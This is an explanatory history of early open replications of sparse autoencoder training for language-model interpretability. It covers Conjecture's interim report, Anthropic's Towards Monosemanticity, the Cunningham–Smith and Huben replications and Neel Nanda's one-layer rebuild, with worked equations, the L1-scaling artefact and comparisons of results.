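# Early open replications of sparse autoencoder training and the origins of SAELens and dictionary_learning

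## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why did outsiders write their own training code?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a larger one to rewrite those numbers as a sum of a few parts that a person can understand. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network by working out what its components do. Its use on language models took off in 2022 and 2023, when Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pursued it in parallel. Both published descriptions of the method without their training code, so researchers elsewhere wrote their own code, at first for very small models. Two shared software libraries, dictionary_learning and SAELens, grew out of those scripts.

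### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point inside the network, the model computes a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Both blocks read from a running sum, called the residual stream, and add their results back to it.

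In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues identify three places to attach an SAE: the residual stream, the MLP and the attention heads. The MLP has two different vectors. Its hidden activations are the values of its neurons, and its output is the smaller vector that the block writes back to the residual stream. Conjecture and Anthropic both began with the hidden activations. Anthropic's model had 512 neuron values per token and a residual stream of 128 numbers, so an SAE built for one would have the wrong shape for the other.

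Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a network because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. The paper named this superposition. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. For example, a text is rarely in Arabic and Korean at the same time, so one neuron can serve several languages without much confusion.

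Dictionary learning can undo superposition by finding more directions than the data has dimensions, such that every activation is approximately a sum of just a few of them. Many familiar methods for finding structure in data cannot do this, since they return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Recovering 4,096 feature values from 512 numbers would normally have no unique answer, but requiring nearly all of the values to be zero makes the problem solvable. Bricken and colleagues recount that Yun and colleagues had already applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer, though with fewer features than dimensions.

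A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates dictionary learning with relatively little compute. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms and chose the SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the language model cannot access. An SAE has nearly the same architecture as an MLP block, so it should be about as good at recovering features as the model is.

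### The equations, and one forward pass by hand

Write x for the activation and f for the list of feature values. The SAE computes f from x, then an attempted copy of x, written x̂, from f:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of the matrix W_e is one feature's encoder vector, which detects the feature. The matching column of W_d is that feature's decoder vector, which the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The decoder vectors have length 1 and together form the dictionary. The vector b_e shifts each feature's firing threshold. The autoencoder subtracts the decoder bias b_d at the start and adds it back at the end, so the features only have to account for how an activation differs from a fixed centre.

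Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature values multiplied by a constant λ, the L1 coefficient. The aim is to keep L0, the number of features active on a token, low. But L0 is a count and has no gradient to train on, so training uses the L1 penalty instead.

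Suppose an SAE has three features and its input is an activation of two numbers, x = (3, 1). The decoder vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder vectors are the same three to keep the arithmetic easy. b_d is (1, 0), and b_e is −0.2 for every feature.

1. Subtracting the decoder bias leaves (2, 1).
2. Multiplying by the three encoder vectors gives 2, 1 and −2, and adding b_e gives 1.8, 0.8 and −2.2.
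3. ReLU turns the last value into zero, so f = (1.8, 0.8, 0).
4. The reconstruction is (1, 0) + 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (2.8, 0.8).

The SAE's reconstruction is off by 0.2 in each position, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The L1 norm is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and L0 is 2. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.08 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.34.

The third feature is needed for other tokens. For x = (−0.2, −1.6), the same steps give f = (0, 0, 1.8), a reconstruction of (−0.08, −1.44), a squared error of 0.04, an L1 norm of 1.8 and an L0 of 1. Feature values are never negative, so no combination of the other two features could have pointed in that direction. The average L0 over the two tokens is 1.5, and people report averages of this kind.

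The penalty also makes feature values too small. In the first example, the SAE would rebuild x perfectly with feature values of 2 and 1, but the loss is lowest at 1.95 and 0.95, because closing the remaining gap would increase the L1 penalty more than it would reduce the error. A commenter on Conjecture's report worked out a more extreme case, in which a single feature has to reproduce the number 2 and λ is 1. The loss is then lowest when the feature's output is 1.5.

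The formula is also easy to misread. Bricken and colleagues print the squared error as a sum over the numbers in x, as above, but state just below it that they take the mean, while the L1 term stays a sum. In the two-number example, this only halves the error. With 512 neurons, it divides the error by 512, so the same λ gives the L1 term 512 times as much weight relative to reconstruction. Someone who copies the formula and misses that sentence gets a very different autoencoder.

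### What Conjecture and Anthropic released

In Conjecture's interim report, published on 13 December 2022, the researchers first tested SAEs on toy data. They drew random directions as the true features, twice as many as the data had dimensions, and built each data point by adding up a few of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. After training SAEs on this data, the researchers found the highest cosine similarity between each true feature and any decoder vector, then averaged these values. With a suitable L1 coefficient, the SAE recovered nearly all the features. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the data well while learning the wrong directions.

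Their results on a real language model were much less clear. They trained SAEs on the MLP activations of their own six-layer transformer, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. One of the authors later strongly suspected that these SAEs were undertrained. The same author also regretted the report's guess that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream held over 100,000 features. Readers had taken that guess more seriously than its caveats warranted.

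Conjecture's researchers wrote that they would release code with any final report they decided to publish, and that leaving it out reduced the overhead of sharing interim results. Their next publication, *Minor sparse coding update* by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, was a set of ten slides. It reported that results from the language model and the toy data matched more closely after the researchers shrank the model's residual stream to 16 dimensions and made the toy data more crowded. By June 2023, outsiders rebuilding the method were describing the original code as proprietary.

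The missing code caused trouble almost at once. One plot in the interim report showed a suspiciously clean power law between dictionary size and the L1 coefficient at which the penalty became too strong. A reader asked whether the researchers were dividing the loss by the number of dimensions somewhere. They were, because they averaged the feature values in the L1 term. The written method had left out this step, which the reader could have found in one line of the training script. An author corrected the text.

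Anthropic's paper of 4 October 2023 is much more detailed. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 features, and wrote an appendix of advice for people who wanted to do the same. The appendix gives the batch size (8,192), the number of training steps (1 million), the initial decoder bias, and the steps at which they reset features that had stopped firing. They trained the transformer on the Pile, a public collection of text, rather than in-house data, to make the work easier to reproduce. They also put online a table of the training runs and a browser for the features of 90 dictionaries, with example texts and the output tokens that each feature makes more likely.

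Anthropic did not include the training code with the paper. The browser lets visitors look up a feature that fires on Arabic script and see how it affects the model's predictions, but finding such a feature in any other model meant writing a trainer from the appendix. The open code that the paper mentions is by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic who had replicated the core results on an open-source one-layer model. Anthropic printed his summary among the comments at the end. He released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and a training codebase that he called very rough.

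Anthropic has continued to publish SAE ideas as short written accounts. In *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), members of Anthropic's fellows programme describe an SAE trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. An outsider trying to rebuild the experiment can therefore at least start from the same network, which was impossible with the one-layer model of 2023.

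### Who replicated whom

Outside work on sparse autoencoders did not begin with hobbyists copying results Anthropic had already published. One reader made this mistake in a review posted under Conjecture's report, describing the work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. The reader withdrew the remark after another commenter objected that neither the dates nor the contents fitted.

The first open replications rebuilt Conjecture's work, and they came out in June 2023, four months before Anthropic's paper. Bricken and colleagues say as much in their own account of related work, where they credit Conjecture's researchers with concentrating on the SAE while Anthropic was still exploring it as one of several approaches. They list partial replications by Cunningham and Logan Smith and by Robert Huben, followed by Smith's and Cunningham's work on a six-layer model. (They also describe Conjecture's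 transformer as having one layer, which is a slip.)

When the interim report appeared, a commenter from Anthropic wrote that a team there had already been working on very similar things, also with autoencoders trained by gradient descent. Trenton Bricken had commented on the report before publication, and he had done his own replication by June 2023. Outside researchers later contributed to Anthropic's work too. Callum McDougall, who had written a set of public SAE exercises, and Cunningham both co-authored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), Anthropic's follow-up on a full-sized Claude model.

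The dates below come from *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, except for the date of Anthropic's paper, which comes from the paper itself.

| Date | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 | Conjecture's interim report, without code |
| 30 April 2023 | Slides from Sharkey, Braun and Millidge on a smaller language model |
| 2 June 2023 | Open replication of Conjecture's toy-data results, with code |
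| 16 June 2023 | Open replication of Conjecture's method on small transformers |
| 5 July 2023 | Smith's report of more than 600 seemingly interpretable features in a small language model |
| 17 July 2023 | Cunningham's comparison of SAE features with alternatives, using automated scoring |
| 21 September 2023 | LessWrong post on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues |
| 4 October 2023 | Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, with a written recipe and a feature browser |
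| 23 October 2023 | Nanda's replication of Anthropic's paper, with code and two trained SAEs |
| 29 November 2023 | McDougall's SAE exercises |
| 5 December 2023 | Sam Marks's open-source dictionaries and training infrastructure |
| 2 February 2024 | Joseph Bloom's open-source SAEs for every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 Small |

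## What did the first open replications find before Anthropic published?

The first open replications repeated Conjecture's experiments on synthetic data and then on a very small language model. Both reproduced the main results. They also showed that one striking pattern in Conjecture's plots came from a scaling choice in the loss. The same people then applied the method to public language models and, in September 2023, published a comparison of SAE features with neurons and older methods.

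### Conjecture's synthetic data

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge avoided this problem in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* by building data from features they chose themselves, 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of about five of these, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. The researchers also wanted some features to occur together. A commenter objected, and one of the researchers agreed, that the procedure correlated only the features' probabilities, and that once those were set, the features occurred independently.

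The SAE then had to recover the 512 directions from the sums alone. It had separate encoder and decoder weights and no decoder bias. The researchers' score, the average of each true feature's best cosine similarity to any decoder vector, has this formula:

MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(d_j, t_g), where cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here t_g is one of the G true features, d_j is one of the SAE's decoder vectors, and MMCS is the mean max cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the SAE has found every true feature exactly. The score doesn't depend on the order of the features, which matters because an SAE may learn them in any order.

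Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has learned (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The best match for (1, 0) has a similarity of 1, and the best match for (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9. An SAE that had learned only the blend (0.71, 0.71) would still score 0.71, because that vector is the best match for both true features. Extra decoder vectors don't lower the score, and the researchers noted that it ignores redundant copies of a feature.

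In an SAE with 512 features, L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 gave good recovery. Dictionaries up to eight times larger did almost as well. The larger dictionaries seemed to need larger L1 coefficients, which meant searching over dictionary size and L1 coefficient together. The replications did not reproduce that finding.

### Why the real language model was harder

The true features of real activations are unknown, so the researchers couldn't use the formula and instead looked for indirect signs of the right settings. One was the appearance of dead features. In the synthetic data, these almost never appeared until the dictionary had more features than the data did, so the first dead features might mark the right dictionary size. Another sign was a range of L1 coefficients over which both parts of the loss stayed roughly flat.

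They also measured whether separately trained dictionaries agreed. If two SAEs both learned the true features, their decoder vectors should match, whereas two SAEs that learned wrong features probably learned different ones. So the researchers computed the MMCS between the smaller dictionary's decoder vectors, used in place of the true features, and each larger dictionary. They expected agreement to peak when the smaller dictionary was the right size, and reported that it did in the synthetic data.

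A reader who wrote an explainer of the report in June 2023 interpreted that plot differently. Agreement seemed highest for a dictionary with half the true number of features, which is too few. The reader guessed that a small dictionary learns the most common true features individually, rather than blends of several, and so matches part of a larger dictionary very well. If so, high agreement is evidence that the smaller dictionary's features are real, but poor evidence that the dictionary is complete.

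The real data came from the second layer of a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters and 1,024 neurons per layer. None of the signs worked as hoped. Dead features did not appear even in a dictionary of 102,400 features, the loss plots had no clear peak, and the agreement between dictionaries never exceeded about 0.4. Conjecture listed several possible reasons:

- The dictionaries might still have been too small, or their training too short.
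- Real activations might contain noise that the synthetic data lacked.
- A real feature might be a spread of similar directions rather than a single one.
- MLP activations are mostly positive, while the random directions in the synthetic data had negative parts too.
- The synthetic data had only twice as many features as dimensions, which might be far too little superposition.

Sharkey and colleagues tested some of these in January and February, and covered the work in slides from April 2023. They increased the number of features in the synthetic data to eight times the number of dimensions, and made the feature frequencies follow a power law. Their smaller language model had 64 neurons per layer, and they attached SAEs to its third layer. They suspected that too little SAE training had caused the earlier mismatch, but they had changed the language model and the synthetic data at the same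 time, so it is unclear what caused the closer match in the slides.

They estimated, very tentatively, that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One fired on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The slides also list a random sample of 31 features. Six are labelled "polysemantic", some with a question mark, and several others mix unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im". Even so, finding about 600 easily labelled features in 64 neurons was a much better result than the one in the December report.

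### Rebuilding it in the open

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith, who also publishes as Logan Riggs, posted their version of the synthetic-data experiment on 2 June 2023. In *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, they said they were sharing the code so that others could test and extend it. They remade Conjecture's plots of the MMCS with the true features, the number of dead features, and the agreement between dictionaries. They also mentioned replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

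The replication was only partly independent, because Sharkey answered the pair's questions and Pierre Peigné, who had been working on faster ways to initialise these SAEs, supplied some of the code that generates the data. A mistake in the data setup could therefore have carried over. The replication does show that the result did not depend on anything hidden in Conjecture's training code, which mattered because an SAE is simple enough that outsiders could reasonably expect to rebuild it.

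Two weeks later, on 16 June, the pair reported the same exercise on a language model. Cunningham used nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact public training script, to train a transformer with six layers, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 128 neurons per layer. Training took about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards and reached a loss of 5.13 on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. That loss is equivalent to guessing each token from about 170 equally likely options. Conjecture's larger model had reached a loss of 3.07 on Wikipedia text. Cunningham's model was small enough to study with little compute, but it had not learned very much.

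Cunningham and Smith recovered all of the core results from the slides. They also plotted the best-match similarity of each feature separately and found two distinct groups. Features in one group had a near-identical partner in the larger dictionary. Similarities in the other group peaked at roughly 0.25 to 0.4, about what random directions would give. Conjecture had reported a single mean for each pair of dictionaries. In the new experiment that mean fell as the dictionaries grew, which on its own might suggest that large dictionaries stop finding real features.

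The mean can fall even when a larger dictionary finds more repeatable features. In an invented example, a dictionary of 100 features has 60 with a partner at 0.95 and 40 unmatched at 0.3, for a mean of 0.69. If a dictionary of 400 has 120 matched and 280 unmatched at the same values, its mean is about 0.5. Cunningham and Smith saw this pattern as dictionary size grew, with the number of matched features still rising but the number of unmatched ones rising faster.

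They could not settle whether more training would turn the unmatched features into matched ones. Agreement rose slowly as training continued. The number of features with a partner above 0.9 similarity rose more noticeably, and they suggested freezing those features while disturbing the rest. Disagreement between dictionaries has remained a problem. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several SAEs trained from different starting weights, which improved both feature stability and reconstruction. Conjecture had suggested a related approach in 2022, averaging the most similar features from several dictionaries.

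Cunningham also found that, apart from two outliers, the features were spread across neurons at least as widely as random directions. This went against some models of superposition, in which a network uses its neurons' nonlinearity to screen out interference and each feature might therefore be expected to involve only a few neurons. Cunningham measured the spread with the Simpson diversity index, which gives the effective number of neurons that a vector is spread over, so a vector spread equally over ten neurons and absent from the others scores 10. A random vector over this model's 128 neurons scores about 82. The features that recurred across dictionaries averaged 85, and those that did not averaged 83. "Sparse" in the name of the method refers to how rarely features fire, not to how few neurons they involve.

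The texts that activated the features most strongly usually had clear themes, but the pair declined to claim much from this before comparing the features with neurons, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions along which data varies most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. They planned to have a language model judge the comparison, at about 20 cents a query, and asked readers for a few thousand dollars to pay for it.

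### The diagonal lines

While replicating the heat maps in Conjecture's report, the group noticed that the diagonal line in them followed a constant ratio of dictionary size to L1 coefficient. A diagram by their collaborator Robert Huben made this clear. The line was the clean power law that had puzzled a reader of the report, and the division that the reader had suspected caused it. It had looked like a fact about features, with larger dictionaries able to tolerate larger coefficients.

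Written out, with h for the number of values in an activation, J for the number of features in the SAE and α for the L1 coefficient, Conjecture's loss was:

L = (1/h) ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J) ‖f‖₁

Multiplying everything by h does not change which SAE is best, and it puts the loss into the form given earlier, with an effective coefficient of

λ = αh/J

In the synthetic data h was 256, so an SAE with 512 features had λ = α/2 and one with 4,096 features had λ = α/16, a penalty eight times weaker for the same α. But the data had about five active features per point regardless of dictionary size, so the L1 norm of a good solution stayed about the same. To keep the same effective penalty, a researcher had to raise α in proportion to J, which explains the diagonal line. Once the group removed the division, a single L1 coefficient worked across a broad range of dictionary sizes.

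The division was deliberate. One of the researchers at first defended it as a way to keep the two settings independent, so that the penalty would not swing wildly as the dictionary grew, but it had the opposite effect. Sharkey later called it "pretty silly of me" and said it had made the right settings needlessly hard to find. He credited Smith, from memory, with spotting the problem. The weakening penalty may also partly explain why Conjecture saw no dead features in its largest language-model dictionary, where λ would have been only a hundredth of α.

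The synthetic-data result and the method held up in open replication, but a supposed law about hyperparameters turned out to be an artefact. Someone discovered this because they had to write the loss themselves and run it at many sizes.

### From tiny models to Pythia

By July 2023 the group had switched to Pythia, a family of public language models from the research collective EleutherAI, and was studying the residual stream instead of MLP activations. Its members now included Aidan Ewart and Huben, and Sharkey supervised. The group reported its results in September in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

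They mainly studied Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, and Pythia-410M, whose residual stream has 1,024. The SAEs had between half and eight times as many features as the activation had numbers. Each SAE used the transpose of its decoder as its encoder and had no decoder bias. Each trained on 5 to 50 million activations from the Pile, and a run took under an hour on one data-centre graphics card, which made the method practical for people outside large companies.

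**Automated scoring.** To compare thousands of features, the group adapted a procedure that OpenAI had developed for neurons:

1. Run the language model over 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the fragments on which the feature fires most strongly, and ask for a description of what it detects.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the description and ask it to predict the feature's values on ten other fragments, five where the feature fires strongly and five at random.
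4. Take the correlation between the predicted and the real values as the feature's score.

A score of 1 means the description predicts the feature perfectly. Individual scores varied widely. The first five features of an SAE on layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the best of these as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names. The feature that scored −0.11 had the description "actions performed by a subject or object", which is too vague to predict anything.

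The main comparison covered 150 features per method in each layer of Pythia-70M, with SAEs of 1,024 features. The SAE features scored higher on average than PCA, ICA, random directions and the individual dimensions of the residual stream. The gap was large in the early layers and then shrank. At layer 4 the SAE scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer it gave almost no improvement. The researchers suggested that features in late layers may be better described by their effect on the output, which the scoring procedure does not measure.

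There are some reasons to be cautious about these scores. ICA, the strongest rival method, learned from about 4 million activations, fewer than the SAEs, because the group had found no version that would run on its graphics cards. The procedure also skips any feature that fires in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so the averages leave out the rarest features. Finally, strongly firing fragments are easy to tell from random ones, which raises every method's score. When the group scored on random fragments alone, all the scores dropped, but the SAE features still scored higher than the rival methods, especially in the early layers.

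*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported that measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. The September 2023 comparison instead used random directions in a trained model as its control. It shows that SAE features are easier to describe than arbitrary directions, but a good description of when a feature fires does not establish that the model learned to use that feature.

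**Editing a specific behaviour.** The group's other main experiment addressed use more directly. Pythia-410M had to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is Bob. The researchers wrote a second version that replaced Bob's name with Vanessa's, then tested how much of the model's internal state they had to change to turn its predictions for the first sentence into those for the second.

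They ran the model on both sentences and encoded the residual stream at one layer with the SAE. They then changed the activation x at each token of the first sentence:

x′ = x + Σ_{j∈S} (f̄_j − f_j) d_j

f_j is the value of feature j on the original sentence, f̄_j is its value on the altered one, d_j is its decoder vector, and S is the set of features the group chose to swap. The search algorithm ACDC ranked the features by how much each swap helped, using 50 examples. The group measured success by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

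At layer 11, swapping SAE features moved the predictions as far towards the target as PCA did, with fewer swaps and smaller changes to the activation. An SAE trained without the L1 penalty had no such advantage, so sparsity mattered, not just the extra directions. This is stronger evidence than the scores, because it measures how the model's predictions change when its activations are edited. Unlike PCA, however, the SAE could not represent the whole activation, so swapping its features always left some distance to the target, and sparser SAEs left more. The experiment also covered only one task.

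The researchers also examined a few features by hand. One fired mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's prediction of "s", the token that follows the apostrophe in "let's". Others fired on apostrophes only in particular contexts, such as "I'll" or "don't". The researchers also traced a last-layer feature that predicts closing brackets back to features in earlier layers, by removing each earlier feature in turn and measuring how much the last-layer feature's activation fell.

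When the group replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. This is a serious loss, since perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. In preliminary, unreleased tests on GPT-2 Small, the group narrowed the perplexity gap to 2.6 by also training the SAE to preserve the model's predictions.

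Results were worse on MLP activations. In an SAE with twice as many features as there were neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to score, leaving fewer active features than neurons. Early layers did better, and untying the encoder and decoder weights kept more features active. Even so, the group concluded that its training pipeline could not reliably learn dictionaries larger than the number of neurons for MLP activations.

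The paper also weakened one of Conjecture's starting assumptions, that there is one correct set of features. If there were, a plot of reconstruction error against L0 might show a bend at the point where the SAE had found them all. The group varied the L1 coefficient and found a smooth curve with no bend. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments. The two groups of features in the June replication suggest otherwise, since some features recurred. These findings can both be true if SAEs repeatedly find a core of common features and split up the rest in ways that depend on the settings.

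### The sparse_coding repository

The paper links to its code in a public GitHub repository called sparse_coding. SourcePulse's *sparse_coding*, a third-party summary of the repository, describes tools for training many SAEs at once with different L1 coefficients, on one or several graphics cards. A separate script runs the automated scoring on SAE features and on PCA, ICA and random directions. The paper's experiments required both, since they varied the L1 coefficient and then compared the SAEs with those other methods.

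After Anthropic's paper appeared in October 2023, the group said it planned to clean up the code, add simple ways to train dictionaries, and train more SAEs for the Pythia models and probably for GPT-2 Small. One reader replied that a clean codebase would be very useful, particularly if it included Anthropic's method of resampling dead features. A group member had already put residual-stream SAEs for both Pythia models online, with a notebook and some simple training code.

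But sparse_coding did not become the common library. SourcePulse reports that the repository is inactive, states no licence, and directs users to another package, sparse_autoencoder, for easier use and better practice. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists a package of that name that installs with one command, follows Anthropic's recipe by default, and lets users replace one component at a time. The most likely explanation is that sparse_coding was research code built around one paper's choices, when most newcomers wanted to reproduce Anthropic's work. The missing licence would also have discouraged people from building on it.

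### Huben's comparison with Anthropic

Three days after Anthropic published, Huben described how the two projects differed. He is the first author of the 2024 conference version of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. He warned that he had not shown the comparison to Anthropic and might have misdescribed some of its work.

| | Huben's group | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
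| Part of the network | Residual stream | MLP hidden activations |
| Language model | Pythia, 6 and 24 layers | Custom model, 1 layer |
| Parameters outside the word embeddings | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000, by Huben's estimate |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Untied |
| Decoder bias | No | Yes |
| Activations used to train each SAE | 10 million | 8 billion |
| Dead features | Left alone | Resampled |
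| Language model used in automated scoring | GPT-3.5 | Claude 2 |

In his group's scoring, GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 only made the predictions. The range in the paper is 5 to 50 million activations, not the flat 10 million in the table, so Anthropic's training set was 160 to 1,600 times larger per SAE.

Huben also showed that the decoder bias makes less difference than it seems to. Anthropic's encoder subtracts b_d from the activation before multiplying by W_e. Since

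W_e(x − b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e − W_e b_d),

an ordinary encoder bias can absorb that subtraction completely. What remains is the constant that Anthropic's SAE adds to its output, which his group's SAE had no way to produce.

Both teams checked their features by reading examples by hand, running automated scoring and measuring how a feature changes the model's predictions. Only Huben's group tested how many features it took to change the model's behaviour on a set task, and only they traced features across layers. Anthropic's model had just one layer, so it traced features across successive tokens and found pairs that together help the model write names in capitals joined by underscores. Anthropic also asked Claude whether a feature's description would predict particular next tokens.

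Huben regarded the two projects as a form of replication, because both had built on Conjecture's report or at least resembled it, and each team had been pleasantly surprised to learn of the other. He did not know how directly the report had influenced Anthropic. The agreement is encouraging because the two set-ups differed so much, but with so many differences we cannot tell from the comparison why Anthropic succeeded on MLP activations where his group had struggled. Anthropic had untied the weights, resampled dead features and used far more data, and had also worked on a much smaller language model.

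## Did Anthropic's one-layer result hold up when Neel Nanda rebuilt it?

Anthropic's result mostly held up. Less than three weeks after the paper came out, Nanda reported in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (October 2023) that he had trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and could interpret a good share of its features. However, he checked interpretability only very informally, and one result looked quite different from Anthropic's. More than half of his features fell into a cluster that hardly ever fired, and he couldn't make sense of them.

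### The two experiments

Nanda used his own public one-layer model, gelu-1l. GELU is a smoother version of ReLU that lets small negative values through. The comparison below uses A/1, the SAE that Anthropic analysed in most detail.

| | Anthropic's A/1 | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to train the language model | 100 billion tokens of the Pile | 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code |
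| Residual stream | 128 numbers | 512 numbers |
| MLP neurons | 512 | 2,048 |
| SAE features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activations used to train the SAE | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Loss recovered | 79% | 92% |
| Dead features | 4% | None |
| Ultra-low-frequency features | 7% | About 60% |

Each SAE had eight times as many features as its model had neurons. But Nanda trained four times as many features as Anthropic on a quarter of the data, or about 120,000 activations per feature, compared with 2 million for A/1. His run took about 12 hours on one A6000, a workstation graphics card, so a single researcher could afford to repeat it.

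Nanda's first few SAEs failed because he had set the L1 coefficient too high, which killed almost every feature. He settled on 0.003. Unlike Anthropic, he shuffled activations in a buffer because he lacked the disk space to store 2 billion of them, and he reset rare features by simply re-initialising their weights. A bug also let the decoder vectors drift away from length 1, and he warned that it might have affected his other results. The replication was not fully independent, because Anthropic's researchers had shown him their preliminary results and advised him on training, but his code, language model and training data differed from theirs.

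### What reappeared

Suppose the language model's loss is 3.0 when it runs normally and 5.0 with its MLP activations set to zero. Then 92% loss recovered means a loss of 3.16 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations. Nanda also tried mean ablation, which replaces every activation with the average activation. This recovers 25%, or a loss of 4.5 in the example, even though a constant vector carries no information about the text. His SAE closes about 89% of the gap between the mean-ablation loss and the normal loss.

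Wider SAEs and less sparse SAEs both recover more, so Nanda's 92% is not a better result than Anthropic's 79%. Anthropic's own SAE with 131,072 features reached 94.5%. Arthur Conmy, who ran his own experiments on gelu-1l, ranked width as the most important part of the recipe in *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (December 2023). Nanda did not report his SAE's sparsity (L0) next to the 92%. Conmy worried about interpreting an SAE that recovers only 79%, because deleting the activations is a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues also questioned the baseline. They thought their percentages were overestimates and found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similarly high ones.

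To check interpretability, Nanda looked at the first eight features outside the ultra-low-frequency cluster, and six of them seemed to make sense. Among those he described were:

- a feature for headlines and title case, which depended mostly on a single neuron and made tokens that begin with a capital letter more likely
- a feature that fired on phrases such as "and I" and made "'ll" more likely
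- features that fired on one particular token, such as "though"
- a feature that fired on the token after "de", "se" or "le"

Nanda said he had not studied this rigorously. With a sample of eight features, the true interpretable share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The sample also left out the 60% of the dictionary that he couldn't interpret, so if three quarters of the other features are interpretable, they make up only about 30% of the whole SAE.

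Anthropic's check was much more careful. Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the paper, scored 412 ranges of activation strength from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He included weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one in its strongest examples. Out of a maximum of 14, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not even guess what the neuron represented. Nanda did not compare his features with neurons, so his replication supports the claim that many features are interpretable but does not test whether they are much more interpretable than neurons.

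The single-token features are the weakest part of his evidence. As a control, Anthropic shuffled the weights of its transformer, which destroys what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. That SAE still learned many features for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", though Anthropic could not make much sense of the SAE's other features. A feature that fires on "though" may therefore reflect the text more than the model. The "and I" feature is harder to dismiss because it responds to a context and makes a sensible next token more likely.

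Nanda also measured how many neurons each feature involves. He squared the decoder weights of each ordinary feature and calculated what share of the total came from its largest neuron and what share from the next nine. About 4% of features depended mainly on one neuron and another 4% on a handful. He classed the remaining 92% as dense, meaning that the top ten neurons accounted for less than 35% of the total. This surprised him because he had expected features to involve few neurons. Cunningham had found much the same in the June replication, and Anthropic's feature for Arabic script also fits, since 27 neurons had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude.

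However, a dense feature can still differ from a random direction. In a random direction over 2,048 neurons, the top ten would account for only about 5% of the total, so a feature could be well above that and still count as dense. Nanda found that almost every feature's weights had far more extreme values than a random direction's, so individual neurons still matter. He could not rule out that the true features involve fewer neurons and that the SAE had learned noisy versions of them.

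Nanda had released the weights, so readers could check things he had not. One reader compared the decoder vectors of the ordinary features and found that their cosine similarities varied about twice as widely as those of random directions. Nanda thought the numbers were probably too small to mean much. But Anthropic had reported that features cluster into groups with similar effects on the output, and such clusters would produce this pattern.

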